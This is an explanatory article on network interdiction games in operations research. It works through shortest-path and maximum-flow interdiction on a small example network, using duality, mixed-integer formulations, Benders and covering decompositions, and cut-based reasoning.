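# Network interdiction games: how an evader and an interdictor compete over routes, flow and detection

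## The network, the two players and the order of play

A network interdiction game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players, an evader and an interdictor. The evader travels through a network or sends goods through it. The interdictor spends a limited budget on attacking or inspecting parts of the network to delay, reduce or detect the evader's movement. The network may be a road system, a railway or a set of border crossings, and the evader may be an army's supply service or a single smuggler.

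Network interdiction belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics. One of its earliest cases was a 1955 study of Soviet rail traffic into eastern Europe. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) follows the field from its founding models to recent ones in which the players lack information or act more than once. In the core problem, which Nehme (2009) describes in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, an interdictor alters a network knowing that an adversary will then do the best they can on whatever remains. That foresight makes the problem a game. An interdictor who just bombs the busiest road may achieve very little, because the traffic moves to another road.

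### The network

A directed network consists of nodes, which represent places, and arcs, which are one-way links between nodes. The evader moves from the source, s, to the sink, t. A path is a chain of arcs from s to t that visits no node twice. Each arc has some numbers attached, and the interdictor's goal determines which ones matter. The running example has four nodes, s, a, b and t, and five arcs.

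| Arc | Length | Capacity | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-a | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| s-b | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| a-b | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| a-t | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| b-t | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The lengths can be read as hours of travel and the capacities as truckloads per day. The detection probability is the chance that an inspector posted on an arc catches an evader who uses it. An inspector on a-b catches everyone who passes, while one on b-t catches one evader in four. An arc without an inspector carries no risk of detection in this example.

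Three paths lead from s to t:

- s-a-t, with length 1 + 5 = 6
- s-b-t, with length 4 + 1 = 5
- s-a-b-t, with length 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

The arc between a and b runs only from a to b, so there is no path s-b-a-t. The quickest route therefore has the most arcs, and it depends on the small connecting arc a-b.

Researchers usually assume that inspections on different arcs succeed or fail independently. The probability that an evader crosses a whole route undetected, called the route's evasion probability, is then the product of the probabilities of crossing each inspected arc undetected. With inspectors on both arcs of s-a-t, it is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

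### Flow, cuts and the bottleneck

A lone traveller takes one path, but a supply service can use all of them at once, so its movement is best described as a flow. A flow assigns an amount to each path, and the total crossing any arc cannot exceed that arc's capacity. The value of the flow is the total that arrives at t. In the example, the evader can send 5 units along s-a-t, 3 along s-b-t and 1 along s-a-b-t, for a value of 9. This fills every arc except a-b, which has room for one more unit.

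Could a cleverer assignment deliver 10? To see that it could not, divide the nodes into two groups, one containing s and the other containing t. The arcs that lead from the source's group to the sink's group form a cut, and the capacity of the cut is the sum of their capacities. Removing all the arcs of a cut stops all movement from s to t. The example has four cuts:

| Source's group | Arcs in the cut | Capacity |
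|---|---|---|
| s | s-a, s-b | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| s, a | s-b, a-b, a-t | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 |
| s, b | s-a, b-t | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| s, a, b | a-t, b-t | 5 + 4 = 9 |

A cut includes only arcs that leave the source's group. When that group contains s and b, arc a-b is not in the cut because it points into the group.

All flow from s to t must cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. Two of the cuts have capacity 9, so the flow of 9 above is the largest possible. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the greatest flow from s to t always equals the smallest capacity of any cut. This is because once no more flow will fit, even after rerouting, extra flow from s can reach only some of the nodes, and every arc from those nodes to the rest is full. These full arcs form a cut, and the flow uses all of its capacity.

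According to the lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005), Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, first gave the theorem in a report of November 1954, for networks whose links have no fixed direction. Their paper *Maximal Flow Through a Network* shows that the theorem still holds for several sources and sinks if any source may supply any sink, but can fail if each source must supply its own particular sink. In their small example network, links with a total capacity of at least 4 must be cut to disconnect every pair, yet no more than 3 units can get through. An interdictor facing two smuggling rings with different customers therefore cannot assume that the capacity of the bottleneck equals the amount the rings can deliver.

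### The budget and the payoff

Interdicting an arc uses resources. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, give each arc an interdiction cost, such as the one, two or three air sorties needed to destroy a bridge. A plan is feasible if the total cost of its chosen arcs does not exceed the interdiction budget. In the simplest versions, every arc costs 1, so the budget is the maximum number of arcs the interdictor can interdict.

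An attack affects an arc differently in different models. It may add a delay to the arc's length or reduce its capacity to zero. In the detection games, it places an inspector or a sensor on the arc, and traffic still passes, at some risk of detection.

The payoff is the number the two players compete over, which may be the length of the evader's route, the amount of flow, or the probability of detection. A game is zero-sum when one player tries to maximise this number and the other tries to minimise it, so that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) uses a typical zero-sum payoff. The travelling side, Blue, incurs a time or distance penalty for each arc on its route, plus an extra penalty for each of those arcs that the interdicting side, Red, has disrupted. Blue minimises the total penalty and Red maximises it.

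Depending on the game, the interdictor tries to maximise travel time or detection, or to minimise flow. The mathematics is the same either way, except that "min" and "max" change places.

### Who moves first

In a sequential game, the interdictor acts first and the evader responds after seeing the action. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) describes the standard version for travel time. The interdictor picks arcs within the budget, and each chosen arc becomes slower by a known delay. The evader then takes the shortest path given these delays. The interdictor can work out this response in advance, so it chooses the arcs that make the evader's shortest path as long as possible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and optimisation researchers call the players the leader and the follower.

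In a simultaneous game, which some interdiction papers call a Cournot game, neither player sees the other's choice before acting. The players need not choose at the same moment. As Nehme points out, it is enough that neither can find out what the other has chosen. For example, the game is simultaneous if the interdictor sets up a checkpoint at midnight and the evader drives off at dawn without knowing where it is.

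How much is it worth to move second? Let x be the choice of the player who wants the payoff f(x, y) small, and y the choice of the player who wants it large. If the minimiser commits first, the result is v₁ = min over x of max over y of f(x, y). If the maximiser commits first, it is v₂ = max over y of min over x of f(x, y). Write (x₁, y₁) for the choices that produce v₁, and (x₂, y₂) for those that produce v₂. Then:

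1. v₁ = f(x₁, y₁) ≥ f(x₁, y₂), because y₁ is the maximiser's best reply to x₁.
2. f(x₁, y₂) ≥ f(x₂, y₂) = v₂, because x₂ is the minimiser's best reply to y₂.
3. Hence v₁ ≥ v₂.

So min-max is at least max-min, and the second mover in a zero-sum game never does worse than if they had moved first. Moving second gives the maximiser v₁, the larger number, and the minimiser v₂, the smaller one. The argument doesn't depend on the network, but it requires the payoffs to be exact opposites.

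The gap between the two can be as large as the game's full range of payoffs. Suppose one person hides a coin in either hand and another guesses which, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The payoff is 1 if the hider has to show the coin before the guess, and 0 if the guesser has to speak before the coin is hidden.

### Mixed strategies

Both players in the coin game can protect themselves by being unpredictable. A pure strategy is a single definite action, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible actions. If the hider picks a hand by a fair toss, the guesser's expected payoff is one half whatever the guess. If the guesser picks by a fair toss, it is also one half, wherever the coin is. Since either player can guarantee this expected payoff, one half is the value of the game, which is the expected payoff when both choose optimally.

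Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* applies the same idea to inspections. The evader assigns a probability to each path, and the interdictor assigns a probability to each arc where it could place its single inspection point. For the example network, this gives a table of five arcs by three paths. Each entry is the arc's detection probability if the path uses that arc, and zero otherwise.

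Min-max equals max-min exactly when the game has a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. Nehme cites a theorem of Fan that guarantees such a pair under two conditions, along with some continuity. First, each player's set of options must be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any blend of two permitted options is also permitted. Second, a blend must be at least as good for the player who chooses it as the average of the options blended. Pure interdiction plans fail the first condition, since a plan that destroys half of one bridge and half of another is not permitted. Mixed strategies meet it, because a blend of two probability distributions is another probability distribution. They also meet the second, because the expected payoff of the blend is the average of the two expected payoffs.

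With mixed strategies, then, the order of play does not matter, provided the first mover reveals only the probabilities. If a checkpoint is equally likely to be on either of two roads, an evader who knows only those odds has to guess, while one who can see today's checkpoint can take the other road. In the sequential interdiction games the evader sees the actual plan, so randomising gives the interdictor no advantage. The expected result of a random plan is an average over definite plans, each met by the evader's best response, and at least one of those plans does at least as well as the average.

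### Linear programs and their duals

Much of the theory relies on linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of quantities while keeping other weighted sums within fixed limits. Finding the greatest flow is a linear program in which the quantities are the amounts sent along each path and the limits are the capacities.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that finds the tightest bound on the optimal value of the first. The dual of the flow problem gives each arc a weight of zero or more, so that the weights along any path add up to at least 1. Each unit of flow then uses arcs with a total weight of at least 1, so the total flow cannot exceed the sum of every arc's capacity times its weight. In the example, the arcs s-a and s-b form a cut. Giving these two arcs a weight of 1 and all others 0 meets the condition, because every path starts with one of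 the two, and it bounds the flow by 6 + 3 = 9. By the duality theorem, the tightest bound equals the optimal value whenever the original program has an optimum. Dantzig and Fulkerson (1955) derived the max-flow min-cut theorem from this result in *On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks*.

Duality has two further uses in interdiction. First, it proves that a finite zero-sum game has a value, because the programs that find the two players' best mixed strategies are duals of each other and so have the same optimal value. Second, it turns the sequential game into a single minimisation. An interdictor who wants to reduce flow must choose the plan that minimises the maximum flow, and ordinary software cannot solve a problem in that form. Replacing the inner maximum with its dual, which is a minimum, gives one minimisation over plans and prices together. Royset and Wood present such a formulation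 for the flow problem, and Smith and Song list dualisation among the most common ways of solving interdiction problems.

The method requires the evader's own problem to be easy to solve. *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (2026) states that most successful interdiction models meet this condition, and reports no known general method for approximating the answer for models that don't.

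### Why large problems are hard

Even with the problem flattened, the interdictor still faces yes-or-no choices, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Those problems include many in scheduling, packing and routing, and nobody has found fast methods for all of them. Reducing the maximum flow as far as a fixed budget allows is NP-hard, although computing the maximum flow is fast.

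It is still unknown whether fast methods for NP-hard problems exist. Many researchers had assumed not only that they don't, but also the stronger exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard NP-hard problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that week. NP-hardness still means that no polynomial-time method is known, but it is now a weaker reason to expect exponential running times.

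The label also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so small cases may be easy. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) considers an interdictor who wants to lengthen the routes between several pairs of nodes. For any fixed budget b on a network with m arcs, the number of possible plans grows no faster than m to the power b, so a computer can list and evaluate them all in polynomial time. With 1,000 arcs and a budget of two, there are 499,500 pairs of arcs to try, which a modern computer can do easily. With a budget of ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The example network has only five arcs, so a reader can check every plan by hand.

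## Lengthening the shortest route

In shortest-path interdiction, a sequential game over travel time, the interdictor slows or destroys arcs within the budget, and the evader then takes the shortest remaining path.

With nothing in the way, the evader in the example network takes s-a-b-t, which lasts 3 hours. Suppose the interdictor can destroy one arc:

| Arc destroyed | Evader's best remaining path | Hours |
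|---|---|---|
| s-a | s-b-t | 5 |
| s-b | s-a-b-t | 3 |
| a-b | s-b-t | 5 |
| a-t | s-a-b-t | 3 |
| b-t | s-a-t | 6 |

The best target is b-t, whose loss doubles the length of the trip. Losing any of the three arcs on the quickest path closes that path, but only b-t also lies on s-b-t, the evader's second choice.

When the interdictor can destroy several arcs, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Destroying s-b alone doesn't delay the evader and destroying a-b alone adds 2 hours, but destroying both adds 3, because the evader would otherwise use s-b to get around a-b. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* gives a five-node example in which the interdictor wants to raise the sum of the distances between all pairs of nodes. Removing one arc adds 19 to the sum and removing another adds 14, but removing both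 adds 39. So the interdictor can't rely on scoring each arc separately and destroying those with the highest scores.

### From a max-min problem to a single program

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, gave the formulation on which later work builds. The arc from node i to node j has a length c_ij, a delay d_ij that interdiction adds to it, and an interdiction cost r_ij. The budget is B. The interdictor sets x_ij to 1 for each arc it interdicts and to 0 for the others, and the evader sets y_ij to 1 for each arc on the chosen path and to 0 elsewhere. The game is then

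max over x of min over y of Σ (c_ij + d_ij x_ij) y_ij,

where the interdictor must keep Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B and the evader's arcs must form a path from s to t.

Israeli and Wood turn this into a single maximisation by replacing the evader's problem with its dual, which takes five steps:

1. Treat the path as a flow of one unit that leaves s and arrives at t, with as much entering every other node as leaving it. Let the evader split the unit among several paths. This is no help to the evader, because the cost of a split is a weighted average of path lengths, and an average is never below the smallest number in it.
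2. Hold the plan x fixed and give every node i a label π_i, with π_s = 0. For any flow of one unit, the sum of (π_j − π_i) y_ij over all arcs equals π_t. At every node in between, the flow coming in adds the label and the flow going out subtracts it again.
3. Require π_j − π_i ≤ c_ij + d_ij x_ij on every arc. The sum in step 2 is then at most the length of the evader's route, so π_t is a lower bound on the length of every route.
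4. Make π_t as large as these requirements allow. The true distances from s meet all of them, since the distance to j can't exceed the distance to i plus the length of the arc between them. With these labels π_t is exactly the length of the shortest path, so the bound is tight.
5. Put this maximum where the evader's minimum was. Both players' problems now maximise, and they merge into one.

The result is:

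maximise π_t over x and π, subject to

- π_j − π_i ≤ c_ij + d_ij x_ij for every arc
- Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B
- π_s = 0, and every x_ij is 0 or 1

This is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its dual variables are node labels, and the label of a node on the evader's best path is the distance from s to that node after the attack. In the example, before any attack, the labels are 0 for s, 1 for a, 2 for b and 3 for t. If the interdictor adds a long delay to b-t, the constraint on that arc becomes slack and π_t can rise to 6. It can't rise further because the arc a-t keeps it at most 5 above π_a, and the arc s-a keeps π_a at 1 or less.

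### When arcs can be lengthened by any amount

The yes-or-no choices make this program hard to solve. Suppose the interdictor can instead lengthen an arc by any amount at a fixed price per unit. Let x_ij ≥ 0 be the length added and r_ij the price. The constraint on each arc becomes π_j − π_i ≤ c_ij + x_ij. Since no variable has to be a whole number, the problem is now an ordinary linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even for a large network.

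Researchers studied this continuous version about 25 years before Israeli and Wood's paper. Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, asked how long the shortest path can become for a given budget. Golden (1978), in *A problem in network interdiction*, looked for the smallest budget that makes the shortest path at least a target length τ. Both papers reduce the task to a minimum-cost flow problem, which is to send a given amount from s to t at the lowest total cost when each arc has a capacity and a cost per unit of flow.

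The interdictor's best result can be found by solving minimum-cost flow problems, even though there is only one traveller. Suppose each unit of budget lengthens one arc by one unit, and take k paths that share no arcs and have total length T. Each arc lies on at most one of these paths, so spending a budget of B raises their total length to at most T + B. The shortest of them is no longer than their average, so the evader has a route no longer than (T + B)/k. For a given k, this bound is lowest when the paths have the smallest total length. Finding those paths is a minimum-cost flow problem in which k units are sent and each arc has a capacity of 1 and a cost equal to its length. By duality, the interdictor can achieve the lowest bound over all values of k. Fulkerson and Harding call the computation parametric because it follows the minimum-cost flow as the amount sent changes. If arcs differ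 in the budget needed to lengthen them by one unit, that amount replaces 1 as each arc's capacity.

The example has two ceilings. The single path s-a-b-t has length 3, which gives 3 + B. The paths s-a-t and s-b-t share no arc and have a total length of 6 + 5 = 11, which gives (11 + B)/2. There can't be three separate paths, since only two arcs leave s. The shortest route is the smaller of the two numbers, so it is 3 + B for budgets up to 5 and (11 + B)/2 after that. The following plans achieve it:

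| Budget | Added to s-a | Added to b-t | s-a-t | s-b-t | s-a-b-t | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The first 3 units go on b-t, for the same reason it was the best arc to destroy. After that, more delay on b-t is useless because the evader can take s-a-t. The next 2 units go on s-a, which lies on both paths then tied at 6 hours. At a budget of 5, all three paths are tied and no arc lies on all of them, so each further hour of delay takes 2 units. In Golden's version of the question, a target of 8 hours requires 5 units and a target of 10 hours requires 9.

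Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, describes the continuous optimum as equalising a family of tied shortest paths across a minimum cut. In the example, that cut consists of s-a and b-t, the arcs that lead out of the group containing s and b. The path s-a-b-t crosses both arcs, so it becomes longer than the other two paths once the budget passes 5.

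In this version, each extra unit of budget lengthens the shortest route by at most as much as the unit before it, because the greatest length the interdictor can force, plotted against B, is the lowest of several straight lines. This need not hold when the interdictor destroys whole arcs, since destroying a second arc can lengthen the route more after the first is gone than it would alone, as with s-b and a-b.

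### Destroying an arc by means of a long delay

Israeli and Wood's program only adds delays, so it has to represent a destroyed arc by a delay so long that the evader would never use the arc. One delay they suggest is the number of nodes times the length of the longest arc, which is 4 × 5 = 20 hours in the example. No path can be that long, since a path has fewer arcs than the network has nodes.

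This is correct but makes the program slow to solve. Solvers for mixed-integer programs usually work by branch and bound. They first let every x_ij take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an upper bound on what the interdictor can achieve. Then they fix one arc as interdicted or not interdicted, compute a new bound for each case, and discard a case once its bound is no better than a plan they have already found. If the bounds are loose, they can discard few cases.

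The bounds from the continuous game can be very loose. Suppose the interdictor may destroy one arc, and destruction is modelled as a delay of 20 hours. In the fractional problem, the interdictor can "destroy" 47.5% of s-a and 52.5% of b-t, which splits the 20 hours between the two arcs and gives a bound of (11 + 20)/2 = 15.5 hours. The true answer is 6 hours. A delay of 200 hours would raise the bound to 105.5 hours.

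A delay that is too short is a worse problem, because it makes the answer wrong. With a delay of 2 hours on b-t, the evader would drive across the destroyed road and arrive after 5 hours, so the program would value b-t at 5, no better than s-a or a-b. The shortest delay that works for b-t is 3 hours.

*An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* uses sets of paths that the budget can't destroy completely to find a short but safe delay without first solving the problem. In the example, one removal can't close both s-a-t and s-b-t, so the evader always has a route of 6 hours or less. A destroyed arc therefore needs only enough delay to bring every path through it up to 6 hours. This gives 3 hours for s-a, a-b and b-t, 1 hour for s-b, and none for a-t. With these delays, the fractional bound falls from 15.5 to exactly 6, so the solver doesn't need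 to search further.

The choice of delays also mattered in the paper's tests on larger networks. These covered 229 networks of up to 100 nodes, with an interdictor trying to lengthen the routes between all pairs of nodes and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The solver finished 52 of the problems when every arc had the same delay, and 190 when the delays were set by the best of the paper's rules. On the 196 problems where every rule produced a fractional bound, the average gap between that bound and the best known answer fell from 102.5% to 4.6%. Computing the delays took a median of 0.17 seconds.

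### Adding the evader's paths one at a time

Israeli and Wood also developed methods that avoid giving the whole program to a solver at once. One is based on Benders decomposition, a general technique for splitting a large optimisation problem into two smaller ones that exchange results. Here the interdictor's part is the master problem and the evader's part is a shortest-path calculation. The loop runs as follows:

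1. Solve the master problem. It chooses a plan x and makes a number z as large as possible, subject to the budget and to one constraint for each evader path found so far. Each constraint says that z can't exceed the length of that path under the plan.
2. Find the evader's shortest path under this plan, which is easy even on a large network.
3. If the length of that path equals z, stop. Otherwise add the path to the master problem and start again.

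The master problem includes only some of the evader's paths, so its z is an upper bound on what the interdictor can achieve. The proposed plan achieves the length of the path found in step 2, so the best plan so far gives a lower bound. If step 2 finds a path that is already in the master problem, z is no greater than that path's length, so the two bounds meet and the loop stops. The network has a finite number of paths, so the loop must end.

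The example takes three rounds when the interdictor can destroy one arc and destruction means a delay of 20 hours. The loop starts with no interdiction:

| Round | Arc destroyed | Evader's path | Length | Upper bound after adding the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | s-a-b-t | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | s-a | s-b-t | 5 | 23 |
| 3 | b-t | s-a-t | 6 | 6 |

After the first round, the master problem contains only the path s-a-b-t, and destroying any of its three arcs appears to delay the evader until hour 23, so the choice of s-a in the table is arbitrary. The second round adds s-b-t, and b-t is the only arc on both paths. Destroying it leaves s-a-t, and once the master problem includes that path, no plan can guarantee more than 6 hours.

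On a network this small, the loop ends up listing all three paths, so it saves no work. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A road that forks and rejoins 20 times in a row offers more than a million paths. *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (Viens, Hart and Ferris, 2025) gives this as the reason for using the method here, since the interdictor only needs to consider paths short enough to tempt the evader, and the loop finds those as it goes.

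Viens and his co-authors also use the finished loop to list plans that are nearly as good as the best one. The master problem never underestimates a plan, so every plan that is truly within a chosen tolerance of the optimum also appears to be within it in the master problem. One can therefore list the candidates there and check each with a single shortest-path calculation. In the example, a tolerance of one hour adds s-a and a-b to the list, with 5 hours each. These alternatives might help an interdictor who can't reach b-t, and they also matter when the travel times are rough estimates.

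### Super-valid inequalities

The upper bound of 23 hours in the table barely helped, and a longer artificial delay would have made it worse. Israeli and Wood's remedy is to add constraints they call super-valid inequalities. Unlike an ordinary valid inequality, which must not exclude any permitted plan, a super-valid inequality may exclude permitted plans, even optimal ones, as long as it doesn't exclude all the optimal plans before the search has found one.

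The simplest kind comes from an observation that *Logic-Based Benders Decomposition for Wildfire Suppression* (2022) also uses for its own problem. Suppose the evader's best reply to some plan is a path P that is no longer than the best result found so far. Any better plan must interdict at least one arc of P that this plan does not. Otherwise the evader could still take P at the same length or less, so the new plan would not improve on the best result.

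When interdiction destroys arcs, P contains no interdicted arc, and the rule is simply that a better plan must destroy some arc of P. In the example, the three rounds produce three such rules:

- x_sa + x_ab + x_bt ≥ 1, from s-a-b-t
- x_sb + x_bt ≥ 1, from s-b-t
- x_sa + x_at ≥ 1, from s-a-t

The first two rules leave b-t as the only possible single target, and b-t fails the third, so no plan is better than 6 hours and the search ends. This argument doesn't use the artificial delay of 20 hours. Israeli and Wood built a separate algorithm, the covering decomposition, on these rules and recommended it for problems in which arcs are destroyed. Its master problem is only to find a plan within the budget that hits every path listed so far. Once no such plan exists, the best plan already found is optimal.

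If the delays are finite and fairly short, the rule can be stronger. Suppose a path takes 3 hours, each of its arcs can be delayed by 1 hour, and the interdictor already has a plan that achieves 5 hours. Interdicting two arcs of the path would only bring it up to 5 hours, so a better plan must interdict at least three. This is another reason to keep artificial delays short when they stand in for destruction, since with a long delay the rule might require interdicting only one arc.

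### How fast the methods are

In Israeli and Wood's own tests, the decomposition methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the mixed-integer program directly. Super-valid inequalities also made the direct approach faster. Decomposition has kept part of this advantage even with better software and better-chosen delays. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* reran the covering decomposition in 2026 on the grid networks from Israeli and Wood's paper, with one source and one sink, and found that it was still the fastest method.

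The covering decomposition did badly when the interdictor had to consider all pairs of nodes at once. It finished 13 of 124 such problems within the time limit, while direct solution with well-chosen delays finished 116. With many pairs, each rule requires a better plan to hit at least one of the paths used by any pair. Together those paths include most of the network, so almost every plan satisfies the rule and each round rules out few plans.

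Solving the problem directly can also be quick when the delays are real ones. Yeh applied the dual formulation to a model in which a defender slows an attacker by obstructing both nodes and edges. In all 18 cases on grids of three or five rows, a free solver proved its solution optimal for the part of the objective that measures the attacker's delay, and 17 of them took under ten seconds. It couldn't do so within the time limit for 18 larger cases, which went up to 15 rows by 30 columns. Yeh's earlier work had used a heuristic, a search method that isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and the exact answers showed that its published averages were 3.55% too low.

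An interdictor who needs only an estimate can get one quickly from the argument about separate paths. Engelhardt (2026), in *Shortest Path Interdiction and Solution Diversity*, takes a set of paths with no edge in common and computes the best the interdictor could do if the evader were limited to them. The real evader has more options, so the result is an upper bound on what the interdictor can achieve. One fast calculation gives this bound for every possible budget. On random grids and the road network of Rome, the bounds were on average about 10% from the optimum, sometimes equalled it, and hardly got worse as the networks grew. An iterative method can also use them to detect when additional budget no longer has any effect, and stop there.

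### The most vital arcs

An older problem is to find the arcs that matter most to travel between two places. In *Finding the most vital arcs in a network*, Ball, Golden and Vohra (1989) give each arc a removal cost and look for the set of arcs, within a total budget, whose removal most increases the distance from s to t. This is Israeli and Wood's problem with arcs removed instead of delayed. When every removal costs 1 and the budget is k, the problem is to find the k most vital arcs. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, use this version as the interdictor's move in each round of a repeated game.

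The single most vital arc is easy to find. It must lie on the current shortest path, since removing any other arc leaves that path open. One can therefore find it by removing each arc of the path in turn and recomputing the distance. In the example, this means testing three arcs, and the most vital is b-t. Finding the k most vital arcs is NP-hard when k is part of the input.

### When the budget can disconnect the network

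With a budget of two arcs, the interdictor in the example can stop the evader altogether. Three pairs of arcs achieve this: s-a with s-b, a-t with b-t, and s-a with b-t. Each pair makes the shortest path's length infinite, so maximizing that length no longer distinguishes between them.

The mixed-integer program still returns a trip time in this situation, but the number is meaningless. If 20 hours stands for destruction, the program picks s-a and b-t and returns 25 hours, because the evader's shortest route goes through b and crosses the destroyed arc b-t. With 200 hours it would return 205. The other two pairs look worse for the interdictor, at 23 and 203 hours, although they block the evader just as completely.

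The interdictor should therefore first check whether its budget covers a cut. Every plan that blocks all movement must contain a complete cut, so the interdictor should look for the one with the lowest total interdiction cost. This is the minimum-cut problem from the previous section, with the cost of destroying each arc in place of its capacity, and a maximum-flow calculation solves it quickly. If that cut is within the budget, destroying it is optimal and the interdictor doesn't need the shortest-path model. Otherwise, some path survives every attack within the budget, and the model gives a meaningful answer.

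The change of weights affects how cuts compare. The cut consisting of s-a and b-t carries 10 truckloads a day, more than the minimum of 9, but it has only two arcs, so it is no harder to destroy than the other two-arc cuts.

None of this arises if interdiction only slows traffic, because the evader can always get through. When each attack adds 3 hours to an arc and the interdictor can attack two arcs, the best pair is again s-a and b-t, and the resulting 8 hours is now a real travel time. The pairs s-a with s-b and a-t with b-t are also cuts, but delaying either pair leaves the evader a 6-hour route, because s-a-b-t crosses just one delayed arc in each case.

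## Reducing the greatest possible flow

To cut a supply service's deliveries, an interdictor has to reduce the network's capacity, since adding an hour to each trip has little effect on how much gets delivered. Maximum-flow interdiction is also a sequential game. The interdictor destroys arcs within its budget, and the evader then sends as much flow from s to t as the remaining arcs can carry.

Before any attack, the evader in the example network can deliver 9 truckloads a day. If the interdictor can destroy one arc, the best target is s-a, whose loss reduces the flow to 3 truckloads a day. Destroying b-t, the arc whose loss delays a lone traveller most, would leave 5.

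### Moving the attack into the payoff

Let u_ij be the capacity of the arc from i to j. The symbols x_ij, r_ij and B have the same meanings as in the shortest-path game, except that interdiction now always destroys the arc. The evader chooses a flow y_ij on each arc, and v is the total that reaches t. The game is

min over x of max over y of v,

where the interdictor must keep Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B. The evader must keep 0 ≤ y_ij ≤ u_ij(1 − x_ij) on every arc, and must send out of every node between s and t exactly as much as enters it.

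Replacing the evader's problem with its dual doesn't work quite as smoothly here as it did for travel time. The dual multiplies each arc's capacity by a weight, and the capacity now contains x_ij, so the merged program would multiply one variable by another. Royset and Wood avoid this by using a second form of the game, from Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998), *Stochastic Network Interdiction*. A destroyed arc keeps its capacity, but any flow on it comes off the payoff:

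min over x of max over y of v − Σ x_ij y_ij, with 0 ≤ y_ij ≤ u_ij.

Both forms have the same value. The evader's flow can be split into paths, and each truckload adds 1 to the payoff but loses 1 for every destroyed arc on its path. A truckload that crosses one destroyed arc therefore adds nothing, and one that crosses more lowers the payoff. The evader loses nothing by cancelling all of these truckloads, and the remaining flow is allowed under the original rules.

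Since the plan now affects only the payoff, x_ij appears in the constraints of the dual as a term of its own. The merged program is:

minimise Σ u_ij θ_ij over x, π and θ, subject to

- θ_ij + x_ij ≥ π_j − π_i for every arc
- Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B
- π_s = 0, π_t = 1, and every variable is 0 or 1

The labels π describe a cut, with 0 for nodes in the source's group and 1 for the rest. On an arc that leaves the source's group, the right-hand side of the constraint is 1, so the interdictor must either destroy the arc (x_ij = 1) or count its full capacity (θ_ij = 1). On every other arc both variables can be 0.

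Steinrauf (1991) and Wood's *Deterministic Network Interdiction* (1993) introduced this program. Earlier methods often worked only for one application or, like Wollmer's 1964 method, only for planar networks, which have no crossing arcs. According to Cormican's *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems* (1995), the newer model can handle any layout, two-way roads, several sources and sinks, and attacks on junctions. To model an attack on a junction, one splits its node into two, joins them by an arc with the junction's capacity, and lets the interdictor destroy that arc.

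The model assumes that the evader can only reroute flow. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (2026) considers a network user who can also repair damaged arcs at a cost. Each repair is a yes-or-no decision, so the user's problem is no longer a linear program and the duality step fails.

### Choosing a cut and spending the budget on it

The integer program has a simpler description: choose a cut, then spend the budget on that cut's arcs so as to leave as little capacity as possible. Royset and Wood's proof works through the dual, but the result also follows directly from the max-flow min-cut theorem:

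1. Fix a plan, and treat each destroyed arc as an arc of capacity 0, so that the network keeps the same cuts. The evader's greatest flow then equals the smallest capacity of any cut after the attack.
2. The interdictor wants the plan that makes this number smallest. The result of the game is therefore the smallest undestroyed capacity over all combinations of a plan and a cut.
3. Two minimisations can trade places, so one may pick the cut first and then the best plan for that cut.
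4. Destroying an arc outside the chosen cut doesn't change the cut's capacity, so the interdictor should spend only on arcs inside it and destroy as much capacity as the budget allows.

The last step is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with the greatest total value within a weight limit. Each arc's weight is its interdiction cost, and its value is its capacity. When every arc has an interdiction cost of 1, the solution is the B arcs in the cut with the largest capacities.

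For one removal in the example, the four cuts give:

| Source's group | Capacity before | Largest arc | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 9 | s-a (6) | 3 |
| s, a | 10 | a-t (5) | 5 |
| s, b | 10 | s-a (6) | 4 |
| s, a, b | 9 | a-t (5) | 4 |

The smallest number in the last column is 3, so s-a is the best target, and the evader can still send 3 truckloads along s-b-t. Two of the cuts had a capacity of 9 before the attack, but the one around s is better for the interdictor because two thirds of its capacity is in a single arc.

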